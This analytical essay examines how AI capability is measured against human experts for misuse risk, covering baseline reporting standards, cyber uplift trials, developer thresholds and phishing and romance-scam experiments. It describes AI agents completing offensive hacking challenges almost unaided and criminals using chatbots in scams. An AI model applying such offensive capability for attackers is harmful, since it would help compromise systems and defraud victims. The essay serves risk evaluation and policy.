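They were checking model reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which asks developers to disclose nearly all the choices described above. Besides the experts' qualifications, time limit and tools, a report should state how many people took the test and how the developer found them, including any likely bias, such as recruiting everyone from one research group. It should give the human score with a measure of uncertainty, justify its way of summarizing the scores, and disclose any differences between the human and AI versions of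 the test. It should also state what people were paid and how long they spent on the test. In the standard's sample text, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal limits and the fact that weaker models have already far outscored experts. The developer must then offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a danger threshold set by a panel of experts. The standard warns that comparing each model only with other models can hide how capable they have all become.

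These rules cover how developers report a baseline, not how good the baseline is. A developer could satisfy all of them by honestly reporting that its baseline came from four tired volunteers. That report would still be useful, because readers would know to ignore the result.

### Human experts on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious attempt to deal with several human groups at once builds on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a single scale. The method behind it, called the Rosetta Stone, uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. However, the ratings have no obvious meaning on their own, because nothing connects a rating of 2.54 to what a person can do.

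The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the connection by entering human groups into the data as if they were AI models. It then fitted a straight line to the ratings of the three best models available at each date and found when the line reached each group's rating.

| Human group | Rating | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans (mostly crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
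| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The date when AI "crosses" human performance therefore ranges from 2022 to 2027, depending on the group of humans. This span strongly supports the critics and is close to the span in the invented example.

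The individual dates are much less certain because there is so little human data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The domain experts' rating depends on the two conflicting GPQA results and the MMLU figure, which the benchmark's creators estimated rather than measured. The top performers' rating comes from only two people, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the leading player on the GeoBench benchmark. The committee rating includes the 35% from FrontierMath, which is the combined success of eight separate teams rather than a committee's score.

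The lab gives its 2027 projection a 95% CI from May 2027 to March 2028, but this leaves out uncertainty about how good the top performers are. Its dates imply that AI gains about 0.8 points a year on the scale, so an error of 0.4 in the top performers' rating would move the crossing by six months. The lab also wrote that elite individual performance was still out of reach for AI, citing FrontierMath as one of the hardest tests, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

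The groups had also taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI, while domain experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method treated success on any test that was hard for AI as a sign of great ability, so when the lab used all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above the experts. To get a sensible order, the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for humans. This also removed the tasks on which ordinary people had their greatest advantage, so the December 2022 date applies only to technical and scientific questions.

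In a separate experiment, the lab kept all the benchmarks and filled some of the gaps by assuming that more skilled groups would score 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, although the average group still ranked higher than it should. The lab concluded that it needs experts to take easy tests and ordinary people to take hard ones.

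### Why a ladder of human groups helps

Defenders of contests reply that an imperfect baseline is acceptable if the testers state it. Suppose a study finds that AI outscored the median of 12 biologists with PhDs who had eight hours and an internet connection. That result holds for those biologists even if they were the wrong people to choose. A reader who thinks they were weak can use the spread of their scores to estimate how much longer AI would need to pass a stronger group, as in the table of invented numbers.

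Testing several groups removes more of the arbitrariness. Testers can report which groups AI has passed, from novices through working professionals to champions and teams, instead of announcing a single date. The two verdicts on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test then no longer conflict, because the models scored above a strong individual expert and below the experts' pooled answer. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, which include several kinds of human persuader, can be read in a similar way.

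Testers can also use a ladder to settle the argument about whom to choose. If AI beats champions under fair conditions, it matters little whether the mean or the 80th percentile would have been a better baseline. Anyone who still denies that AI has matched or exceeded human experts has to name better people, or conditions under which the same people would do better, and testers can then try them.

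This works only if every group takes the same test under the same conditions, as the upside-down ranking of average humans and experts shows. It is also expensive, because each group needs enough people for a reliable score. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose building a common scale more cheaply by estimating what share of the world's population could do each task. If that share is *p*, the task's level is −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*). If *B* is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task, and one in 100,000 a level 5 task. In principle, this would give "expert level" a definite meaning.

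Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else. They can check the method only by predicting a larger sample's results from a subgroup's. Their human data come largely from school assessments and reasoning tests, which provide little information about skills that perhaps one adult in 100,000 has. For phishing or hacking, testers would still have to recruit professionals.

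Nor can any scale determine which rung matters for safety.

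## The view that matching experts is the wrong threshold

In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biological risk, the second-highest level on its scale, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That rating depends on whether a model can help a novice, so OpenAI didn't have to show that its product had matched any biologist. People who doubt the value of testing AI against experts think this is the right approach. They argue that harm can rise long before AI reaches expert level, because repeated attempts add up when each takes few resources and because AI can give unskilled people new abilities. They also argue that harm can stay flat after AI surpasses experts, if something other than skill was limiting attackers.

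### Volume and cost

The expected harm from one kind of attack is

*H* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *d*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is the number of attempts each one makes, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *d* is the average damage per success. A contest between AI and experts measures only *p*. Because attackers differ so much, it is best to do the sum separately for each group and add the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly wants risk assessments to consider attackers at every level, from novices to the most advanced hacking groups.

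Suppose that an expert costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while an AI costs a twentieth as much and succeeds half as often. An attacker with $20,000 to spend would get these results:

| | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1,000 | $50 |
| Attempts | 20 | 400 |
| Success rate | 40% | 20% |
| Expected successes | 8 | 80 |
| Cost per success | $2,500 | $250 |

The AI's success rate is 20 percentage points lower than the expert's, but it gives the attacker ten times as many successes for the same money. It would match the expert on successes per dollar even if it succeeded only 2% of the time. If AI started at a 0% success rate and gained 10 percentage points a year, it would pass the expert on successes per dollar after about ten weeks, but on success rate only after four years.

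The example favours AI because it assumes failures cost the attacker nothing. A real failure can alert the target or expose the attacker. If each failure costs the attacker $900, a success costs $3,850 with either the expert or the AI. Above $900, the expert costs less per success.

The attacker also needs plenty of targets. Against a single target, $1,000 buys one attempt by the expert or 20 by the AI. If each AI attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. But if the AI can always break into one target in five and never into the other four, its chance stays at 20% however often it tries, which is half the expert's. The volume argument is therefore stronger for criminals who will take any victim than for spies who want one particular organisation. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) similarly distinguished between AI that increases the amount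 of opportunistic crime and AI that makes state-backed groups more capable.

Real AI attempts can be cheap, but the available figures don't give a success rate. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of tests by AISI, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network for around £65 per attempt. An expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack. Completing half the steps doesn't mean succeeding half the time, since an attack that stops halfway may do no damage.

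However, attackers can pay for more steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* applies the same reasoning to incomplete attacks. The company, a US government contractor, found that only one of 18 models could carry out a full attack, but wrote that "this is not the threshold for danger". A model that handles part of a break-in reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point follows from the formula, because attackers can make more attempts when each one takes less work.

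### Why harm can stay flat after a crossing

Suppose a gang steals 100 passwords a month but has enough people to use only 20. If AI writes better phishing emails than any human and the gang steals 200 passwords instead, it still has only 20 victims a month. A mediocre AI would do more harm if it helped the gang use more of the passwords. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottlenecks like this, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

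Defenders can also lower *p*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before similar attacking ability becomes widely available. If defenders use this period well, AI could outperform the best human hackers in tests while real attacks succeed less often.

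*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. The most capable AI needs more and more computing power to run, and defenders may be unable to afford it for every system they have to protect, while an attacker needs to pay only for enough to attack the part they choose. Both predictions are plausible, and a contest between AI and human hackers can't show which is right, because neither side is defending anything.

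### What AI adds to a novice

AI can also raise *N* by turning people who previously lacked the skill into attackers. Aguirre and colleagues tested this directly in a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants were below the level of expert hackers. The half with AI access used models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

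Participants had eight hours to work on three chains of linked attack tasks, which covered networks, operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. On the easiest chain, AI's uplift was 18 points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the other two. The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

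Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. The comparison also excludes everyone who failed, so it may be misleading if AI changed who finished.

A trial of this size can detect only large effects. If half the participants were novices and about half of those succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' uplift would be about ±22 points. The interval for the difference in uplift between novices and trained people would be about ±31 points. The observed difference of 13 points is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more, and RAND presents it as limited.

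Refusals also held back the AI group. Half of its members met them, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much help people got from models with their safeguards on. That is the right measure for judging a product as sold, but it understates what someone could do with a model that doesn't refuse.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The AI solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and otherwise did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

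Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is a reasonable inference, but the study had no novices and no control group. A real novice might choose the wrong target, fail to notice that the agent was stuck, or give up during installation. One AI model also built on progress that a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money. Attackers could benefit from this too, but a run's time and cost may therefore not show what the model could do from a fresh start.

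### How quickly uplift results go out of date

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, only about three months after the last participants finished. The follow-up describes AI as of April, so the finding that non-experts couldn't complete hard attacks with AI was already a poor guide to current risk when it appeared. Models had improved even during the trial. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

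RAND's later study used newer models and had them carry out the attack themselves as agents instead of advising a person as chatbots, so the results can't show how much each change mattered. The university network test by Lin and colleagues suggests that the switch to agents mattered a good deal, since GPT-5's ranking there depended heavily on its scaffold. Testing the 2025 models as chatbots may have hidden much of what they could do.

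Within months, a better model can overturn a finding that AI gives little help, while a finding that it gives a lot usually holds until defences improve or the developer restricts access. A safety decision that relies on a finding of little help should therefore name the models and how people used them, and set an early review date.

Testers can easily repeat a $20 agent test for every new model, which is impractical for a trial with 157 people. It is less risky to infer uplift from an agent's autonomous performance when the agent needs less from its user. If a plain request and an occasional restart are enough, a novice's chance of success should be close to the agent's own. Testers could run the agent test on every major model and save human trials for tasks that agents can't yet complete alone.

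The challenges are also becoming too easy to be useful tests. RAND used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system that no one is defending. Sperisen and colleagues think AI may soon solve nearly all such exercises, and recommend tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Those tests would be more realistic but more expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

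### Should researchers test teams instead of AI alone?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers put too much effort into testing whether AI can beat people and should instead test how well people perform with AI. Their main concern is useful work. Benchmarks influence what developers build, so contests between AI and humans encourage systems that replace workers. These contests also neglect abilities such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty.

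They also argue that solo scores are a poor guide to how well a human-AI team will do. In research they cite by Bansal and colleagues, improving an AI's own accuracy could make the team worse, because people found it hard to predict when the AI would be wrong. In another study they cite, people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89 to 96% accuracy, better than either did alone.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen. Researchers would then use simulated people for quick studies of team performance, and real participants for systems close to release. They suggest a first benchmark that uses real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns.

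They accept that people are expensive to test and vary in skill, including skill at using AI. Simulated people are cheaper, but probably show too little of the fatigue, bias and variety of real ones.

The paper discusses misuse only briefly. It says that tests of dangerous capabilities are already essentially tests of human-AI teams, and that testing AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Part of this applies well to misuse testing. Attackers will use whichever arrangement works best, so a safety tester should try several and report the highest result. The four-condition design would suit tests of hacking with almost no changes.

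But RAND's two studies show that a team test can also underestimate risk. People with 2025 chatbots mostly failed at challenges that an agent later solved almost unaided. The models differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a weak human partner or an awkward interface can hide what an AI can do. A person also doesn't always add much to a capable AI. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, the gain was a negligible two points.

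The rest of the proposal is poorly suited to misuse testing. Kulveit and colleagues want benchmarks that encourage developers to build better partners, but nobody should want better partners for attackers. They count it as a success when users learn from the AI, which in a hacking test would mean training more hackers. They also ask researchers to publish annotated records of people working with AI, and records of attacks could serve as instructions. Misuse testers can borrow the experimental design, but they should keep detailed records private and avoid using the scores as a development target.

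### What the developers' thresholds compare

The leading developers' safety policies are mostly consistent with the critics' view of expert contests. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one threshold for AI that can help people with basic technical backgrounds and another for AI that can replace rare specialists. The table compares the main thresholds for misuse and AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

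| Developer and subject | What the AI must be able to do | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, a science degree | Help to novices |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in a well-funded team | Matching experts |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Matching experts, or measured effect |
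| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help novices create known threats | Help to novices |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert create a novel threat, or complete the whole process alone | Help to experts, or autonomy |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Volume |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Attack well-protected systems without human guidance | Autonomy |
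| OpenAI, AI research, High | Help each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Help to experts |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or make progress five times faster | Beyond experts, or measured effect |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to increase expected severe harm | Help to less-resourced attackers |
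| Google, hacking | Help with major attacks enough to increase expected severe harm | Help to attackers of any skill |
| Google, manipulation | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Effect on people |

Only one of the misuse thresholds, Anthropic's for novel weapons, depends on matching experts. Most of the policies' comparisons with skilled people concern AI research. Google's threshold for manipulation doesn't mention human persuaders, so beating the best debaters is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to reach it.

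Some of OpenAI's wording closely follows the formula for expected harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the same outcome wasn't already possible with existing tools at that scale, for that kind of attacker, or at that cost. An AI that attacks no better than a human could therefore still count as a new danger because it is cheaper.

The policies also compare AI with fixed baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines guard against biocreep, the drift that occurs when testers compare each new model only with the last.

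Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing, and Anthropic describes the new version as a clarification. The change still affects what testers have to measure, because a model that considerably speeds up an expert's work without being able to replace the expert would count more clearly under the old wording than under the new.

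OpenAI's thresholds, which date from April 2025, may change too, since the company is revising its framework.

### Why contests with experts still matter

Defenders of contests can accept the formula and still want experts in the comparison, because the volume argument works only if the AI sometimes succeeds. At a 2% success rate, the AI in the example cost the same per success as the expert, but at 0% it would be worthless at any price. Some tasks are so difficult that every attempt below expert level fails, so making more cheap attempts wouldn't help.

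For such tasks, a shortage of experts may be the main barrier to harm. Anthropic's policy describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. If only a few hundred people have the necessary knowledge, and hardly any of them would help an attacker, then *N* is close to zero for most groups that want such a weapon. An AI that matched those specialists would remove the barrier for every group with the money and access to use it. The danger would then rise at about the time AI matched the experts.

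Contests are also much easier to run than studies of harm. Testers can measure *p* in an experiment, but *N*, *a* and *d* depend on criminals and hostile states, which hide what they do. An increase in attacks might be due to AI, better reporting or a new criminal group. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, but it would show harm only after it had happened. Even Google, whose thresholds refer to expected harm, relies on tests of what its models can do to tell when a threshold is near.

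Comparisons with people may become more important for the most capable systems. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities, with developers proving their safeguards at each stage. The proposal doesn't specify those limits, and nobody could set or enforce them without measuring what skilled people can do.

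Contest organisers can address much of the criticism at modest cost. Once they have recruited experts and built the tasks, they can report the cost per success as well as the success rate, and test one group of novices with AI and another without. The cost per success would indicate how many attempts an attacker could afford, and comparing the novice groups would show whether AI lets people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't.

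## Phishing: can successive measurements be compared?

Hoxhunt tested AI against its red teams three times before announcing in spring 2025 that AI had won. It reports a click rate for both sides in each round, so its figures should show AI overtaking the red teams.

| Round | AI | Humans | AI compared with humans, as Hoxhunt reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
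| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training and now also sells the winning agent, calls this a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans. It adds AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025. But the first is a percentage of the red teams' 4.2% click rate in 2023 and the second is a percentage of their 2.25% click rate in 2025, so adding them isn't meaningful. A ratio makes more sense. For every 100 clicks that the red teams got, the same number of AI emails got 69 in 2023 and 124 in 2025, a rise of 79%. Over the same two years, AI's click rate fell by 4%.

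These answers are so far apart because most of the change was in the red teams' click rate, which nearly halved, while AI's dipped and then returned to about where it started. If the red teams had still managed 4.2% in March 2025, AI's click rate would have been a third lower than theirs. Osterman Research noticed the same pattern and interpreted it as people becoming almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing.

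Hoxhunt argues that the gap between the click rates of AI and the human red teams is more informative than either rate alone. That is fair if recipients had become more careful and both faced the same recipients, because AI then had to improve to keep its click rate steady. But the red teams may also have put in less effort, or recipients may have learned to recognise their style. Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page from July 2026, warns that employees who keep seeing the same small library of tests learn to recognise the tests rather than real threats. A result from November 2024 counts against the second explanation, because human-written emails did much better than AI's among users with more than six months of training, who had presumably seen the most human-written emails.

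### The 2023 test was a different contest

Only the last two rounds tested the same kind of AI. In 2023, ChatGPT and Hoxhunt's social engineers were given the same prompt and one afternoon. Each side produced four emails, and 53,127 users took part. By November 2024, the AI was an agent that had each recipient's role and country. It was also assigned to improve attacks written by humans, which gave it an advantage. Hoxhunt doesn't say how many of the agent's 70,000 messages in each later round were improved human attacks, or whether the human red teams had as much information about the recipients.

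Four emails a side is a very small sample, however many people receive them, because some emails fool far more people than others. *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) describes a Hoxhunt test in which fake calendar invitations fooled up to 24% of recipients, with failure rates four to six times the usual level. If click rates vary between ordinary emails with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four emails has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. AI's deficit in 2023 was 1.3 points, so one unusually effective email could account for it. The mix of recipients mattered too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Humans Still More Effective Than ChatGPT at Phishing*, the gap was widest among Swedes, and AI did best against Americans.

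In the same year, IBM ran a contest with even fewer emails. Its red team spent its usual 16 hours or so on a phishing email, while ChatGPT needed five prompts and five minutes. IBM sent each email to more than 800 employees of one healthcare company, and the human-written email narrowly won. Employees also reported the AI email as suspicious more often. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew after reading the emails, because they expected too many of their staff to fall for them.

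Vumetric's *Generative AI Can Write Phishing Emails, But Humans Are Better At It* (2023) puts the gap between IBM's human and ChatGPT emails at 3%. If that means 3 percentage points, and if about a tenth of recipients clicked, the gap was about two standard errors and barely significant. Even then, it would show only that one email beat another. The human email had a short subject line and mentioned a real wellness programme at the company, while ChatGPT's had a long, gloomy subject line about limited career prospects. The time each email took to produce is more useful to know than the gap, since an attacker who can produce a nearly equal email in five minutes may accept a slightly lower click rate.

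Hoxhunt's last two rounds are easier to compare. AI's click rate rose by about a third, from 2.1% to 2.78%, while the red teams' hardly changed, so the agent probably improved. But the gain reflects the staff's constant revisions as well as any progress in AI generally.

### How firm is the March 2025 lead?

AI led by 0.53 percentage points in March 2025. Hoxhunt reports sending 70,000 AI messages but doesn't give the number of human-written ones, which determines how strong the result is. If the red teams also sent 70,000, the lead is about 6 standard errors, and chance almost certainly doesn't explain it. If they sent only 2,000, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to +1.2 points. The lead becomes statistically significant at about 3,200 human-written messages. Hoxhunt has millions of users and may well have sent that many, so chance variation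 in who clicked isn't the biggest concern.

Both calculations assume that clicks are independent. But people at the same company share a training history and a line of work, and they may warn each other. If 700 companies received 100 AI emails each, another 700 received 100 human-written emails each, and clicks within a company had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about six times as large, and a lead of 6 standard errors would shrink to 2.6. The problem would mostly disappear if every company received both kinds of email, because each company could serve as its own comparison. Hoxhunt doesn't say which arrangement it used.

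Hoxhunt also doesn't say that it assigned recipients at random, and sending more messages can't make up for that. For example, staff at careless companies might click on 4% of phishing emails and staff at careful companies on 1.5%, whoever wrote them. If 51% of the AI emails went to careless companies but only 30% of the human-written ones did, the AI emails would have a click rate of 2.78% and the human-written ones 2.25%. Those are the rates Hoxhunt reported, yet the AI and the humans in this example are equally skilled. Hoxhunt does report that its agent did at least as well as the red teams at every level of user skill, which makes it less likely that the AI emails just went to more untrained recipients, but companies differ in other ways too.

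Osterman Research suggested repeating the study on people who had taken conventional awareness courses instead of Hoxhunt's training. It also suggested testing whether AI's click rate would rise above 2.78% in the next round or fall as people got used to AI-written email. Hoxhunt says that its agents beat elite red teams again in 2026, but it announced the result without click rates. It is therefore still unclear whether the rate rose or fell, and a trend line would still have only the same three points.

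In March 2025, Hoxhunt's agent most likely got more clicks than the emails its red teams supplied. But the series of measurements doesn't establish when AI in general overtook human experts at phishing, because the AI, the task and the recipients' experience all changed during that time.

### University experiments give both answers

Academic researchers have been more open about their methods, but they haven't agreed on whether AI or human experts are better at phishing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment in which AI and human experts tied at 54%. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

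With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and the experts runs from 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in AI's, which is far too wide to establish parity. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and the experiment does establish that tailored AI emails beat ordinary phishing, since AI led the control group by 42 points, with an interval from 20 to 65.

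The human baseline was weaker than the word "experts" suggests. The researchers wrote one email themselves and sent it to everyone in the group, while the AI wrote a new email for each person from a profile it had compiled. The experts' 54% click rate therefore reflects a single email, and in 11 of its 24 copies the link mistakenly ran past the few words it should have covered and over the rest of the text. This error may partly explain the tie between AI and the experts, since 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct version. Leaving out the faulty copies cuts the experts' click rate to 38% and puts AI 15 points ahead, although the interval then runs from 17 points behind to 48 ahead.

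The figures have been repeated anyway. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that AI-generated phishing has a 54% click rate, against 12% for standard malicious messages. These are almost certainly Heiding's numbers, but the article omits the human experts, whose messages also had a 54% click rate.

Heiding had run a similar experiment a year earlier, which provides a second series to compare with Hoxhunt's. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30 to 44% of recipients, emails that followed a human expert's method from 69 to 79%, and ordinary phishing from 19 to 28%. In the later experiment, the click rate was 10 to 24 points higher for the AI emails and 15 to 25 points lower for the human ones. Again, much of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. Ordinary phishing also did worse, so the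 recipients may have been warier the second time or the emails less tempting.

In the largest experiment to include tailored human emails, they drew more clicks than tailored AI emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular awareness training. Tailored human emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients (24 of 99), compared with 10.0% for tailored AI emails. Generic emails drew clicks from about 4%, whether AI or a human had written them. The researchers picked the 100 targets for the human emails at random from everyone with information online. The difference between the tailored human and AI click rates has a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 22 percentage points.

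The human clearly outperformed the AI, but the human was one senior security researcher, who spent seven minutes on each target. The AI was a chain of small models from late 2024 and January 2025. The team ran them on its own computers, partly for privacy and partly to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. The models handled long inputs poorly. Among the people with the most public information, the AI's click rate was only 6.3%, about half its rate for everyone else. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles.

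They reasonably describe the AI result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They also treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, which doesn't follow, because an AI could write better emails than one researcher does in seven minutes. Although the experiment appeared in 2026, it can't show that professional phishers were still ahead of the best AI that year.

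The AI emails cost about 3 cents each. Each human-written email cost nearly $6, assuming the researcher's time costs $50 an hour. AI was therefore far cheaper per click, even in the experiment where it did worst compared with people.

### Romance scams: a longer contest

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation rather than a single click. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then draws the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) compared AI with people at the trust-building stage. Twenty-two participants chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed that both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants, and the humans persuaded 18%. Participants also reported more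 trust in the AI (p = 0.007).

The percentages correspond to 10 people who obeyed the AI and 4 who obeyed the human. Because everyone met both partners, the right test depends on how many people obeyed one but not the other. The p-value ranges from 0.03, if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, to 0.18, if none of them did. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report how many people obeyed both, so the evidence for greater compliance is weaker than the evidence for greater trust.

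The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their work duties. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. The researchers expect real scammers to do better than the staff did. AI beat novices at this task, but the study didn't test it against professionals.

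Their interviews with people from inside scam operations are more informative about the danger. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described AI running the whole scam. The main obstacle they named was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI access. Cheap labour could continue to hold back automation even after AI becomes better at conversation than the workers.

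### How much real phishing does AI write?

If AI had overtaken people at phishing in March 2025, we might expect criminals to have switched to it. Estimates of how many have differ greatly. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, in which researchers trained a detector and checked it for false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which they assumed humans had written. Okeke (2025) gives the resulting shares for spam and for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get money. Baker and Cartier looked instead at phishing that had passed the filters and that Hoxhunt's users had reported. The highest figure comes from the training company KnowBe4 and is repeated in Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven* (2026).

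| Source | Emails counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okeke | Spam | Data to April 2025 | 51% |
| Okeke | Business email compromise | Data to April 2025 | 14% |
| Baker and Cartier | Reported phishing that passed filters | January to November 2025 | Under 5% each month |
| Baker and Cartier | The same | December 2025 | 56% |
| Baker and Cartier | The same | January 2026 | 40% |
| Security MEA | "AI driven" phishing | Six months, published 2026 | 86% |

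The rows measure different things. Spam includes plain advertising, and "AI driven" could include an attack in which AI only chose the targets. Baker and Cartier looked for surface signs such as emojis, coloured boxes and tidy labels in an email's code. That method misses AI text without these signs and wrongly counts human emails that have them.

Hoxhunt's series is still the most useful here, because Hoxhunt is the company that announced the crossing. For eight months after March 2025, AI wrote less than 5% of the phishing that reached its users. The share then rose fourteenfold between November and December. AI can't have become that much better at phishing in a month, so the jump probably came from a few large campaigns or a popular phishing kit that added AI templates. November's sample was also smaller than the later ones.

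The emails were mostly old scams with better grammar and graphics. Personalisation was common but clumsy, and some messages arrived with the blank for the victim's details still unfilled. Hoxhunt's contest instead measured how well a refined agent could write for a particular person. Criminals had adopted the easy uses of AI in phishing, but largely not the skilled personalisation that had beaten the red teams.

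### An experiment that would settle it

A better study would have to separate changes in the AI, the human writers and the recipients, which Hoxhunt's series mixes together. The organisers could resend some old emails in every round. If the human emails of 2023 now fooled 2.5% instead of 4.2% of similar people who had never seen them, the recipients would have become harder to fool, though dated topics might explain some of the drop. If the old emails still fooled 4.2% while new human ones fooled 2.5%, the writers would have got worse. The organisers should also rerun an earlier AI system with its original prompts, which is easiest with a model they can store themselves.

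Each round would need many human writers. Suppose the usual click rate is 2.5% and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a lead of half a percentage point. If the emails were independent, they would need about 15,300 on each side. But if the click rates that professional phishers achieve vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a team of five would have a standard error of at least 0.3 points however many emails it sent, which is too large to detect such a lead reliably. With 30 writers, the organisers would need at least 31,000 emails on each side. Hoxhunt sent more than twice that many AI messages in each of its later rounds.

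The writers should come from several firms, and each should write several emails using the same information about recipients that the AI gets. A third group of emails could come from the same professionals working with AI. Within every company, software should randomly assign which kind of email each recipient gets. Some companies should use conventional training or none, as Osterman Research proposed.

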